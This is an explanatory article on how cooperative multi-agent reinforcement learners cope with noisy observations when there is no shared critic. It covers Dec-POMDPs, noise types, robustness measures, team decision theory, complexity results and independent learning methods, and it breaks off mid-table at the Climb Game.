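# How well multi-agent reinforcement learners cope with noisy observations when they have no shared critic

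## What does it mean to learn as a team with noisy observations and no shared critic?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. In its cooperative form, they pursue a common goal, such as clearing a warehouse floor with robots or holding the voltage steady with controllers at different points of a power grid. Each agent usually has only its own sensors, and real sensors produce errors. Most current methods reduce this difficulty during training with a shared critic, an evaluator that receives more information than any single agent has. Without a shared critic, each agent has to learn from its own unreliable readings and the rewards it receives.

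*Distributed Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Coordination against Noise* (Motokawa and Sugawara, 2022) studies faulty sensors in a simulated game where six robots collect objects on a floor of square cells. At each step, a robot moves up, down, left or right. It picks up an object by entering the object's cell, and it receives a penalty for hitting a wall or another robot. Its sensors cover only a square patch of floor around it and represent that patch as grids of numbers. In the grid for objects, a 1 means that a cell contains an object and a 0 means that it doesn't. A faulty sensor sometimes writes a 1 where a 0 belongs.

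### Reward, policy and critic

A reinforcement learner acts, receives a number called the reward, observes the new situation and acts again. Over many rounds it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The resulting behaviour is its policy. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy as a map from the environment's state to actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less.

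A critic is a learned estimate of future return. Suppose a robot's critic predicts four more objects from its current position, and after the robot turns left, the reward plus the new prediction is five. The result is one better than expected, so training makes the robot more likely to turn left in similar situations. Without a critic, the robot would have to judge the turn by the total for the whole episode, which over 200 steps also depends on 199 other moves and on five other robots.

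Actor-critic methods train a policy with the help of a critic. A common one is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the policy. Q-learning estimates a value for every action and takes the action with the highest value, so it needs no separate policy.

### The Dec-POMDP, and where noise enters it

The standard model of a team like this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Decentralized Training and Execution in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, it has these parts:

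- a set of agents, and for each agent a set of actions and a set of possible observations;
- a set of states, where a state s is a complete description of the world (every robot, object and wall);
- a transition function, Pr(s′ | s, a), the probability that the joint action a, one action per agent, leads from s to s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), which gives the whole team one number;
- an observation function, Pr(o | a, s′), the probability that the agents receive the joint observation o after taking a and arriving in s′;
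- a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor that shrinks later rewards.

The observation function models sensor error. If a sensor has a short range but makes no errors, this function assigns probability 1 to a single observation in each state. If the sensor is faulty, the function spreads the probability over several observations, so one floor can produce several readings, some of which other floors can also produce.

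No agent receives the state, so each has to act on its local history, the sequence of its own past observations and actions. The history matters under noise because repeated readings can be more reliable than a single one. Suppose one cell in twenty holds an object and the sensor flips a reading with probability 0.1. Of 1,000 cells, 50 hold objects and 45 of those show up as full, but so do 95 of the 950 empty cells. A single report of an object is therefore right 45 times in 140, or about 32% of the time. If the sensor reports the same cell as full on the next step too, with an independent error, the probability that the cell holds an object rises to 81%. A policy that reacts only to the latest reading cannot combine the two reports, and Amato notes that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

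The team's joint policy is the collection of these local policies. The probability of a joint action is the product of the probabilities of each agent's action given that agent's own history. So one robot cannot use a neighbour's reading to correct its own unless something outside the basic model transmits that reading.

### A partial view is not a noisy one

Partial views and observation noise are easy to confuse because both are properties of the observation function. In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026), each observation is a fixed function of the state, so an agent may miss most of the world, but what it does observe is accurate. Li (2026), in *SIGMA*, adds an error term εᵢ, so agent i receives õᵢ = oᵢ + εᵢ instead of the correct observation oᵢ. A robot with a narrow view can tell where its view ends, but when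 noise adds false objects to its observations, nothing distinguishes them from the real ones.

The distinction disappears when readings are so noisy that they carry no information. Motokawa and Sugawara compared robots that see a clean patch 7 cells wide with robots that see a patch 9 cells wide, where the sensor flips each reading in the outer ring with probability 0.5. A reading that is wrong half the time carries no information, so both kinds of robot have the same 49 useful cells, but those with the wider patch also have to learn that the other 32 readings are useless.

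Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* that noisy observations make the state only partially observable, even for a single agent that would otherwise see all of it. The agent then has to estimate the state. Noise in its actions doesn't have this effect, because we can treat it as part of the transition function, and the agent still sees which state it reached.

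Experiments rarely vary either noise or how much agents can observe while holding the other fixed. *TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and Soh, 2026) comes closer than most. In one of its tasks, agents search for targets using short-range laser sensors whose readings are always correct. In another, agents sample an unknown field, and their observations contain random error. But the noiseless version of the sampling task also gives each agent a local view of the field, which the noisy versions withhold. A drop in performance from the noiseless version to a noisy one therefore reflects both the added noise and the loss of that view. Only the comparison between the lower and higher noise levels isolates the effect of noise.

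### Kinds of noise

The simplest kind of noise is a random number added to each reading. Li draws it from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, with standard deviations of 1.5, 2.5 and 5.0; Saleh Abadi and colleagues draw it from a uniform distribution, at levels of 0.1 and 0.2. These figures cannot be compared across studies, because an error of 0.2 may be negligible or severe depending on the range of the reading. Noise can also be added to only some of the readings. *OmniPiano* (2026), a set of piano-playing tasks for simulated robot hands, includes a test that adds Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the readings of the hand joints, the keys and the sustain pedal, but not to the notes to be played.

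The natural error in a binary reading is a flip. In Motokawa and Sugawara's game, sensor readings flip between 0 and 1, or between 0 and −1 in the grid that marks cells hidden behind walls. In one version, the probability of a flip grows with distance, from 0.05 near the robot to 0.1 and then 0.2 at the edge of its view. *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies flips to a small two-agent game in which a single bit records whether both agents can see which payoffs are in force. When that bit flips separately for each agent, they no longer have common knowledge of the game, a problem that can't arise with a single agent.

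A reading can also go missing. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning for Navigation via Structured State Abstraction* (2023), each location in view turns into "unknown" with a set probability, as might happen with a worn sensor. That seems a milder fault than a flip, since the agent can at least tell that the reading failed. The fault is more severe in *Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Extremely Noisy Observations* (Kilinc and Montana, 2018), where one agent receives the true positions of all the landmarks, the others receive wrong positions, and nothing in the environment indicates which agent has the true ones.

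Most of these errors are fresh at every step, so a long enough history averages them out. A miscalibrated sensor errs the same way each time, so averaging doesn't remove its error. Glossop and colleagues tested a single agent that balances a pole on a cart, and found that a sudden, lasting offset did much more harm than fresh random error.

In a team, it also matters whether agents' errors are independent or shared. *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes noise drawn separately for each agent, noise common to all agents that take the same action in the same state, and noise common to all agents. That noise appears to affect the agents' movements rather than their sensors, but the same distinction applies to observations. If four robots measure the same distance with independent errors, the average of their readings has half the error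 of one reading, but averaging doesn't help if glare from a skylight misleads all four in the same way. However, robots that share a mistake at least agree with each other, whereas independent errors can send two robots after the same object and leave another unclaimed.

Most experiments use errors that are independent across agents, but the effects of those errors can still be correlated. Li ran trained agents twice from the same situations in StarCraft II battles, once with clean observations and once with noisy ones, and measured how much the noise changed each agent's action values. In the smaller battle, the correlation over time in the size of this change was 0.31 between agents in the same group and 0.08 between agents in different groups. Li interprets this as a sign that cooperation links the effects. Since the groups consist of agents with similar observations, a simpler interpretation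 is that agents in similar situations are sensitive to noise at the same moments.

The number of agents affected by noise also matters. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, disturbed either every agent a little or one agent a lot, and concluded that robustness to one does not carry over to the other. Some of their disturbances are errors that an attacker chooses to do the most harm, which are a different problem from random noise.

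### Noise in training and noise at test time

Li and colleagues train their agents in clean conditions and add noise afterwards, as in the navigation study with the missing readings. This tests how well a fixed policy handles inputs unlike any it trained on. Saleh Abadi and colleagues include noise in both training and testing, so their agents can learn to discount a bad sensor, but they also have to learn from bad data. Bordne and Biedenkapp call the ability to learn a task from noisy samples *learning robustness*, and distinguish it from the stability of a controller already in use.

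Training with noisy observations sometimes helps agents cope with noise, but it can also harm them. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024), PPO agents trained with corrupted laser readings overtook the agent trained on clean readings once the corrupted areas at test time reached a certain size. Agents using another algorithm, TD3, generally gained nothing from the same training. Glossop and colleagues trained and tested PPO on the cart-pole task at many combinations of noise levels, and found that the return fell to nearly zero with any observation noise in training. Bordne and Biedenkapp likewise found that mild observation noise during training badly impaired a different algorithm on the two harder of their three simulated walking and running tasks.

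All three of those studies concern single agents. Noise in training harms a team in a further way, because a robot with bad readings moves erratically and its teammates are learning partly from those moves. Results from the two kinds of test therefore shouldn't be plotted on the same curve.

### Who shares what, and when

Training arrangements differ in what passes between agents while they learn and what still passes between them when they act.

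| Arrangement | Shared in training | Shared while acting |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | Nothing, apart from the reward if the task has a team reward | Nothing |
| Shared critic (MAPPO, MADDPG) | Judgements based on the true state, or on every agent's observations and actions | Nothing |
| Joint value split into per-agent values (QMIX) | One joint value, fitted to the team's reward with the true state as an input | Nothing |
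| Neighbours that exchange information | Observations, messages or learned estimates | Observations or messages; nothing if the exchange covers only learned estimates |

An independent learner trains on its own history and treats its teammates as part of the environment. If it has a critic, the critic is local, meaning it receives only what its own agent receives.

MAPPO, the multi-agent form of PPO, trains every agent with a critic that receives the true state. MADDPG gives each agent its own critic, but every critic receives the observations and actions of all the agents, so MADDPG belongs in the same group as MAPPO. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the critic can be discarded after training without hindering the agents, because it plays no part in choosing actions. This pattern is usually called centralised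 training with decentralised execution. The two main types of shared critic are state-based critics, which use only the true state, and history-based critics, which use what the agents have observed. Lyu and colleagues prove that neither type is strictly better than a local critic.

QMIX follows the same pattern in a different way. Each agent computes its own action values from its local history, and during training a second network mixes them into one value for the team. This team value never falls when an agent's own value rises. So when the mixing network is removed after training, each agent can pick the action with its highest value, and together these actions still maximize the team value.

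The last row of the table overlaps with the others. Kilinc and Montana's agents send one another observations while acting, but they use a shared critic to learn what to send. Li's SIGMA groups agents with similar observations and gives each agent a summary of its own group and the other groups. An agent with this summary can check its own observations against its teammates', so when SIGMA beats QMIX under noise, the extra information may be part of the reason.

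A shared reward is part of the task, and little about how the agents train can be inferred from it. The six robots can each receive the team's total as their reward and still be independent learners. Motokawa and Sugawara instead reward each robot only for its own objects. They still call the problem a Dec-POMDP, although the strict definition requires a reward shared by the team.

Agents can share policy weights, and pool the experience used to train them, without sharing a critic. In *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025), one policy network trains on the experience of all the agents, and each agent then acts with a copy of it. The paper reasonably counts this as centralised training, since the experience has to be gathered in one place. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the weights separate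 so that training aimed at one agent does not alter the others. Li and colleagues found that sharing weights often lowered both ordinary performance and robustness, though they still recommend it for agents of the same kind. If a comparison of local and shared critics also changes the weight sharing, it cannot show which change made the difference.

### Why there may be no shared critic

A shared critic needs joint information in one place during training. A simulator can easily supply this because it already holds the true state. A real warehouse has no record of where every object lies. A central computer there could at best pool six faulty views, and would need a radio link able to carry them. Lyu and colleagues recommend local critics as the default where centralised training is cumbersome or impossible, for instance where no simulator exists.

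Some agents must also learn after they are deployed. Amato observes that if agents can't coordinate beforehand, both learning and acting have to be decentralised. A robot that keeps learning after delivery, while its sensor slowly wears out, may be in the same position even if its makers first trained it in a simulator with a shared critic. That training prepares it for noise only to the extent that the simulated sensor fails as the real one does. Motokawa and Sugawara similarly object that earlier multi-agent methods for handling noise with a central learner or shared critic required knowing the domain and the character of the noise in advance.

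### Two measures of robustness

Robustness here means how little noise reduces a team's return. If J(0) is the return without noise and J(σ) is the return at noise level σ, the reduction is J(0) − J(σ), or that difference as a share of J(0). Li and colleagues instead define robustness as the expected return under disturbance, which is an absolute level. Comparing methods requires both measures because they can rank the same methods in opposite orders.

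In Li's results for a StarCraft II battle of five units against six, the method that won most often without noise won least often at the strongest noise. HYGMA, which groups agents and models their interactions, won 96.88% of episodes without noise and 0.25% at the strongest noise. QMIX won 79.87% and 11.87%.

The fall in return under noise is just as misleading on its own. In the sampling task of Saleh Abadi and colleagues, VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the per-agent values, scored 6.49 without noise, 17.38 at the lower noise level and 18.83 at the higher. VDN had hardly learned the noiseless task, so it had little return to lose, and its rise doesn't show that it copes well with noise. MAPPO lost about a fifth of its return, falling from 39.19 to 37.42 to 31.68, but still finished far ahead. Each method had only one training run, so VDN's rise may also be luck.

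Bordne and Biedenkapp use a third scale. At each noise level, they set the score of a random agent to 0 and the mean score of the best configuration to 1. This suits their question of which method copes best with a given difficulty, because noise pushes all scores towards the random agent's and makes real differences look small. But the scale doesn't show how much performance falls as noise increases, since the best method can score close to 1 at every noise level even if its actual return drops sharply.

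Noise can harm a team's performance without clearly lowering its return. In *OmniPiano*'s noise test, where each agent trained with its own PPO learner, the return stayed largely within the normal variation between runs. But the F1 score for the notes, which penalises both missed and wrong notes, dropped from about 0.29 to about 0.15.

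## How much must noise cost a team whose members cannot share what they see?

When noise lowers a team's return, better training might have prevented part of the drop. The rest is unavoidable, because each agent has to act on a reading that its teammates cannot check. Experiments usually measure only the total drop. To find the unavoidable part, researchers need a task small enough that they can work out the best possible plan by hand.

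### A game with two signals

A hidden state is left or right with equal probability. Two agents each receive a signal that is correct with probability q, and their errors are independent. Each agent then guesses the state without communicating with the other. The team scores 1 if both guess correctly and 0 otherwise.

This is a Dec-POMDP that lasts one step. Each agent has four possible rules: follow the signal, contradict it, always name left, or always name right. That makes 16 pairs of rules. Amato notes that every Dec-POMDP has an optimal deterministic joint policy, so choosing at random cannot improve on the best of these pairs. If both agents follow their signals, they are both right with probability q². If both always name left, they score 0.5. If one follows its signal and the other always names left, they win only when the state is left and the follower's signal is correct, which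 has probability q/2. For any q above 0.5, the other kinds of pair score even lower, so the best separate plan scores q² or 0.5, whichever is larger.

Now suppose the agents can compare signals before they answer. If the signals agree, both agents name that side. If they disagree, the evidence is evenly balanced, so both agents may as well name the first agent's signal. They name the first agent's signal in either case, so they score q, and the second signal adds nothing to their accuracy. Sharing helps only by making the agents agree, and a single bit sent from one to the other would be enough for that.

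| Signal accuracy q | Signals pooled | Each follows its own | Both always name left | Cost of not sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.5 | 0.0475 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.7225 | 0.5 | 0.1275 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The last column is the pooled score minus the score of the better of the two separate plans. At q = 0.85, noise lowers the team's score by 0.15 even if the agents share their signals, and being unable to share lowers it by a further 0.1275.

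The two separate plans are equally good when q² = 0.5, or q ≈ 0.707. Below that threshold, the agents do best to ignore their sensors, even though an agent playing alone would gain from a sensor that is right 70% of the time. The loss from not sharing is also largest at the threshold, about 0.207. It shrinks with better signals because the agents seldom disagree, and with worse ones because they have little useful information to share.

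This complicates the measures of robustness. Below the threshold, the best team's score stays at 0.5 however bad the sensors get, so a graph of score against noise goes flat and the team looks robust. Whether a trained team that always names left has learned badly also depends on q. Always naming left is the best plan available when q is 0.7, but when q is 0.85 it scores 0.2225 less than the best plan.

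The threshold also depends on what the agents know beforehand. If the state is "left" 80% of the time, always naming "left" earns 0.8, and following the signals is better only when q exceeds about 0.894. Unequal sensors make sharing more valuable. If one agent's signal is right 95% of the time and the other's 60%, the team earns 0.57 when each agent follows its own signal and 0.95 when they share.

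A shared critic changes none of these limits, though it may help the agents find the better plan during training.

### More agents

If n agents must all name the state correctly, and each agent's signal is right with probability q, following the signals scores qⁿ on average and always naming left scores 0.5. Following the signals is therefore better only when q is above 2 to the power −1/n, which is about 0.87 for five agents and 0.93 for ten. With sensors that are right 90% of the time, five agents should follow them and score 0.59. Ten agents would score only 0.35 that way, so they should ignore the sensors and always name left.

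The result is very different if only a majority has to be right. Five agents with q = 0.7 then succeed about 84% of the time by following their signals, compared with 78% for three agents and 70% for one, because extra agents average out the noise. In this task the agents also lose nothing by being unable to share. If they could pool their five signals, their best strategy would be to name the side that most signals favour, which succeeds equally often because majority scoring already combines the signals in the same way.

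Between these extremes, the number of agents that must be right matters a great deal. If four of the five must be right, following the signals at q = 0.7 earns about 0.53, barely more than ignoring them. If all five must be right, it earns 0.17. Adding agents can therefore make a team with the same sensors more robust or more fragile, depending on how the task is scored, so an experiment that varies only the number of agents tests the scoring as much as the learning method.

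### Errors in common

So far the errors have been independent. Suppose instead that with probability c both agents receive the same signal, right or wrong, and otherwise they receive independent ones. The expected score from following the signals is then cq + (1 − c)q². At q = 0.7, it rises from 0.49 when c is zero to 0.595 when c is one half and 0.7 when c is one. The threshold falls from 0.707 to about 0.618 and then to 0.5 in the same three cases. When the agents always receive the same signal, they score as much as they would by pooling, because they already have the same information.

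Errors can also hurt the team more than they would if they were independent. If the two agents are never wrong at the same time, the team earns only 2q − 1 by following the signals, or 0.4 at q = 0.7.

The majority task reverses the ranking. At q = 0.7, five agents whose errors are independent succeed 84% of the time, but five agents that always err together succeed only 70% of the time, because they are no more accurate than one agent.

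The statistician David Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as useful as another in every decision problem exactly when the second could be produced by adding noise to the first. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams*, extended this ordering to teams, with added noise that may be correlated between agents. Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked this way. Independent and common errors are such a pair for the five agents, since each is better in one of the two tasks.

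Adding more noise to a sensor can never raise the best score a team can reach, because an agent with the cleaner reading could always add the noise itself. A rise in return like VDN's in the sampling task therefore cannot mean that the noise made a better score possible.

### What team theory adds

The signal game belongs to team decision theory, which Jacob Marschak introduced in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) and later developed in a book with Roy Radner. Varaiya's *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems* (1972) defines the value of an information structure, meaning who observes what, as the highest expected payoff the team can reach with it. In the signal game, separate signals are worth the larger of q² and 0.5, and pooled signals are worth q. The difference is the most the team should pay per round for a link between its members. This is 0.2 at q = 0.7, but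 less than 0.05 at q = 0.95. Arrow's *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* observes that the need for decentralisation rests on the assumption that sending information is costly.

Varaiya also describes a weaker standard than being the best plan. A plan is person-by-person satisfactory if no single agent can raise the team's payoff by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. In the signal game, two plans meet this standard for every q between 0.5 and 1. In one, both agents always name left, and in the other, both follow their signals. At q = 0.85, the first plan scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.7225, but if only one agent switches from the first to the second, the score drops to 0.425. Agents that learn separately can therefore settle on the worse plan.

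An important class of problems doesn't have this trap. Radner proved that if the observations are Gaussian and linear in the unknown state, and the payoff is a concave quadratic function, then some optimal rules are linear, meaning that they multiply the reading by a fixed number. In these problems we can also see what happens to the threshold when the penalty for disagreement is gradual.

Suppose two agents measure a quantity x, which has mean 0 and variance 1, with independent Gaussian errors of variance 1. Agent i reads yᵢ and names a number uᵢ, and the team's cost is

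(u₁ − x)² + (u₂ − x)² + λ(u₁ − u₂)²,

where λ sets the price of disagreement. An agent alone would name half its reading, because half of the variation in the reading is noise. In the team, suppose each agent multiplies its reading by a. The first agent then expects x to be y₁/2 and its teammate's number to be ay₁/2. The number that minimises its expected cost satisfies (1 + λ)u₁ = y₁/2 + λay₁/2, and substituting u₁ = ay₁ gives a = 1/(2 + λ). The weight is a half when disagreement costs nothing, a third when λ = 1 and a tenth when λ = 8.

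So the agents rely on their sensors gradually less as noise increases, instead of ignoring them once the noise passes a threshold. They also discount their sensors more than a lone agent would. A filter that gives each agent its most accurate possible estimate is therefore not enough for the best team behaviour, because each agent must also allow for the noise its teammate has not seen.

### When actions carry information

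In the games so far, the agents act once and at the same time. When they act over several steps, one agent's action can change what another observes, so the team can pass information without a communication link. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) shows how much this can matter, using only two decisions.

The first of two controllers observes, without noise, a number x₀ drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and adds u₁ to it. The second observes the result, x₁, through Gaussian noise of variance 1 and subtracts u₂ from x₁. The team's total cost is k²u₁² plus the square of what remains. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) shows that this cost would be zero if the second controller also knew what the first had observed, because the first could do nothing and the second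 could subtract x₀ exactly. The entire cost therefore comes from the combination of the noise and the separation of the two controllers.

Linear rules are enough in Radner's case, but Witsenhausen found a nonlinear plan that can beat the best linear one, even though everything in his problem is linear, Gaussian or quadratic. The first controller moves x₀ to σ if it is positive and to −σ if it is negative. The second controller then only has to tell these two values apart, which it can do almost without error when σ is large. For k = 0.2 and σ = 5, the best linear plan has a cost of 0.96, while Witsenhausen's has a cost of about 0.404. He described even this plan as far from optimal, because rounding x₀ to more than two values lowers the cost further.

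The first controller puts effort into making the state easy for its teammate to read. A warehouse robot could similarly stop right beside the object it intends to collect, so that another robot could identify its choice even with a poor sensor. In the signal game, suppose the second agent sees the first agent's answer through a sensor that is right with probability p before giving its own. If p is greater than q, the second agent should ignore its own signal and copy the answer it sees, and the team scores pq. With q = 0.7 and p = 0.95, that is 0.665, compared with 0.5 when both act at once. The limits in the table therefore apply only to simultaneous choices. In a longer task, the agents may recover part of the loss if they learn to read each other's actions.

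*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) settles when such signalling is worthwhile in the original problem. When σ is at most one half, a linear plan is optimal however heavily the first controller's effort is penalised. For larger σ, every optimal rule for the first controller is nonlinear when k is below a critical value. That value rises towards 2 as σ grows and is about 1.98 at σ = 5, so Witsenhausen's k = 0.2 is well inside the nonlinear region.

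Lu and Li also prove that a broad class of formulas with finitely many parameters, including ordinary finite neural networks, cannot exactly represent the optimal rules in this region because the rules are too irregular. This does not establish a gap in performance, and a network may still come as close to the optimum as anyone needs.

In a longer chain, each controller reads a noisy version of what the previous one did and must leave a state that the next can read. Zhu and Başar studied such chains with every controller except the last restricted to linear rules. Even so, they found three local minima in one example with three controllers, and the best of them changed abruptly at two values of the initial variance. A small change in conditions can therefore call for a very different plan, much as in the signal game near q = 0.707. Witsenhausen had already warned that gradient descent can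 improve a plan in his problem but cannot be relied on to find the best one.

The difficulty disappears if every agent also knows whatever was known to the agents whose actions affect its observations. The linear Gaussian problem then reduces to the kind Radner studied, as Varaiya explains, and linear rules are again optimal. Agents that see only their own noisy readings generally don't meet this condition.

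### How hard the best plan is to find

The signal game has 16 pairs of rules, but the number grows very quickly with the number of steps. If each agent receives one binary reading before each binary choice and can use everything it has read so far, there are 4,096 pairs of deterministic policies over two steps and about 2 × 10³⁷ over five.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that it is NEXP-complete to decide whether a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents has a joint policy that earns at least a given return within a fixed number of steps, fewer than the number of states. This makes it one of the hardest problems in the class NEXP, whose solutions may take exponential time even to write down and check. Even an algorithm that avoids checking every joint policy therefore cannot solve all such problems in polynomial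 time, and exact methods probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case. Exponential time is enough for a single agent with partial observations.

Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can cover a huge square grid so that all neighbouring tiles match. In the task, the environment picks two positions on the grid at random and reveals one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its position. The team loses a point if the agents name different tiles for the same position, mismatched tiles for neighbouring positions, or the wrong tile for the first corner. Neither agent knows the other's position, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if both have memorised the same correct tiling of the whole grid. Finding a perfect joint policy is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

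Each agent in this proof sees its own position without error, and the problem is hard entirely because of what the agent cannot see. More accurate sensors would therefore not make the general problem easy.

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem is only NP-complete, still hard but much less so, when the agents don't affect each other's movements or observations and their combined observations reveal the full state. Noise usually breaks the second condition, because the combined observations still leave some doubt about the state. The paper leaves open whether the problem is still easier than NEXP without that condition. Even the one-step problem is NP-hard in general, a result that *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* attributes to John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans.

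These results also apply to teams trained with a shared critic, because Bernstein and colleagues assume that a central planner knows the whole model and that only the acting is separate. But the results concern exact solutions in the worst case, so a learner may still do well on a particular warehouse floor. On a task of realistic size, the best plan for agents acting separately is usually too hard to compute, so experimenters can measure how much return a team loses to noise, but not how much of that loss better training could have avoided.

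## How do agents learn to coordinate when each learns alone?

Amato notes that any method for training a single agent can train a team of independent learners, with one copy running for each agent.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a warehouse robot learns with an independent actor-critic method. An actor holds its policy πᵢ, and a local critic Vᵢ values its local history hᵢ. One step of training goes as follows:

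1. The actor turns the history into a probability for each move, and the robot draws one at random. Say that all four moves have probability 0.25 and the robot draws "left".
2. All the robots move at once. This one receives a reward r of 1 and a new observation. It adds the move and the observation to its history, which becomes h′ᵢ.
3. The critic values both histories. If it gives each a value of 4 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the error in its prediction is δ = r + γVᵢ(h′ᵢ) − Vᵢ(hᵢ) = 1 + 3.96 − 4 = 0.96.
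4. The actor's weights change by αδ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), where α is a learning rate and the gradient is the direction that makes the chosen move more likely. With α = 0.1 and one adjustable score per move, the probability of "left" rises from 0.25 to about 0.27.
5. The critic moves its estimate for the old history towards what happened, from 4 to about 4.1 at the same learning rate.

The other robots make the same kind of update at the same moment, each from its own history. Averaged over many steps, each actor follows the gradient

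∇J = (1 − γ) E[ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ],

where Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) is the return to expect after history hᵢ and action aᵢ. In the single step above, δ takes the place of Qᵢ. Subtracting the critic's estimate leaves the average direction unchanged and usually makes the updates less erratic. Lyu and colleagues prove that Qᵢ is an average over everything the teammates might have observed and done, given what agent i observed and did.

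If the agents share a reward and update together on the same episodes, their separate steps add up to one gradient step for the whole team. Amato credits this result to Peshkin and colleagues (2000). Under mild assumptions, the team therefore reaches a local optimum, a joint policy that no small change improves. Amato knows of no multi-agent method that guarantees the best joint policy.

### Q-learning and PPO

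In independent Q-learning, each agent keeps its own action values for every history, and sometimes tries a random action instead of the one with the highest value. After each step it makes the update

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + α[ r + γ max Qᵢ(h′ᵢ, a′) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Because this update doesn't depend on how the agent currently behaves, the agent can store old experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. In a team, however, old experience reflects how the teammates used to behave. Some early deep versions did better without the buffer. A later fix has the agents agree on random seeds beforehand, so that they all replay the same step of the same episode. Even so, independent Q-learning may never settle, and Amato describes the conditions under which it converges as an open question.

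Independent PPO uses each batch of experience for several updates. To limit how far they move the policy, it computes the ratio ρ between the new and old probabilities of the action taken, and maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A ),

where A is the advantage, usually a version of δ that looks several steps ahead. With ε = 0.2, an action that turned out well earns no further credit once its probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.30.

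"Independent learning" covers different arrangements. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), each agent has its own policy, critic and reward. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues gave all agents the team's reward and one shared set of network weights. Amato points out that the standard implementations also share weights.

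### How habits take the place of messages

Suppose two robots can each enter the left or the right aisle, and the team earns 1 if they choose different aisles. At first both choose at random. If one robot goes left 60% of the time by chance, the other earns 0.6 on average by going right and 0.4 by going left, so it learns to go right more often. This raises the first robot's average reward for going left. Eventually each robot settles on its own aisle without exchanging messages, though which aisle each one gets depends on chance.

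Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) show in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* that such habits can depend very little on observation. They trained four independent PPO agents, without shared weights, in a game that rewards the team when agents correctly predict one another's actions. Agents with memory, which saw their neighbours' previous actions, scored 9.97. Blind agents, which received no observations, still scored about 9 because they settled on fixed, predictable actions. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with fixed policies, the scores of all agent types fell to between 4.0 and 4.8. But when the learners trained from the start with two partners that cycled through actions from a random starting point, the agents with memory learned to track the cycles, while the blind agents failed.

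Sensor noise doesn't affect agents that act out of habit without using their observations, so a team can be robust to noise and still fail when a teammate changes. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) compared independent PPO agents on two navigation tasks, adding Gaussian noise of up to half of each reading's normal standard deviation. Returns fell more in the task where actions depended more on current observations. This is the expected result, but the comparison covers only two tasks, which also differ in other ways.

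Returns fell more in Simple Spread, which resembles the warehouse task because agents have to cover separate landmarks without messages. When policies were trained with a shared critic, one agent's history helped predict another's move, even after accounting for everything the other agent had observed. The researchers interpret this as agents adjusting to each other to avoid choosing the same landmark. Policies with memory also scored higher in Simple Spread than policies without it.

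### Teammates that change and explore

The agents' value estimates become outdated as their teammates learn. The robot that drifted right did so because the other was going left. If the other robot changes its habit, perhaps because its sensor has worn out, the first robot's estimates still reflect the old habit. The first robot observes only that the same action in the same place now earns less reward.

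PPO's clipping may help agents coordinate because it slows how quickly each agent's policy changes. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed clipping from both the policy and the critic, performance was poor on all six StarCraft maps they tested, and lowering the learning rate did not compensate. They suggest that clipping prevents updates that would be disastrous for the team. However, clipping also stabilises PPO with a single agent, so the experiment doesn't establish that changes in teammates' policies caused the poor performance.

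Exploration causes a related problem. A robot that collides with its teammate in an aisle may have chosen badly, or the teammate may have been trying a random move. The reward is the same in both cases, and an independent learner cannot always tell the teammate's exploration from randomness in the environment. If observations are noisy, a wrong sensor reading by either robot could also have caused the collision.

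### The Climb Game

The Climb Game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, shows how a good joint action can look bad to each agent. Two agents each choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff.

| | Agent 1 plays u₁ | Agent 1 plays u₂ | Agent 1 plays u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 plays u₁ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
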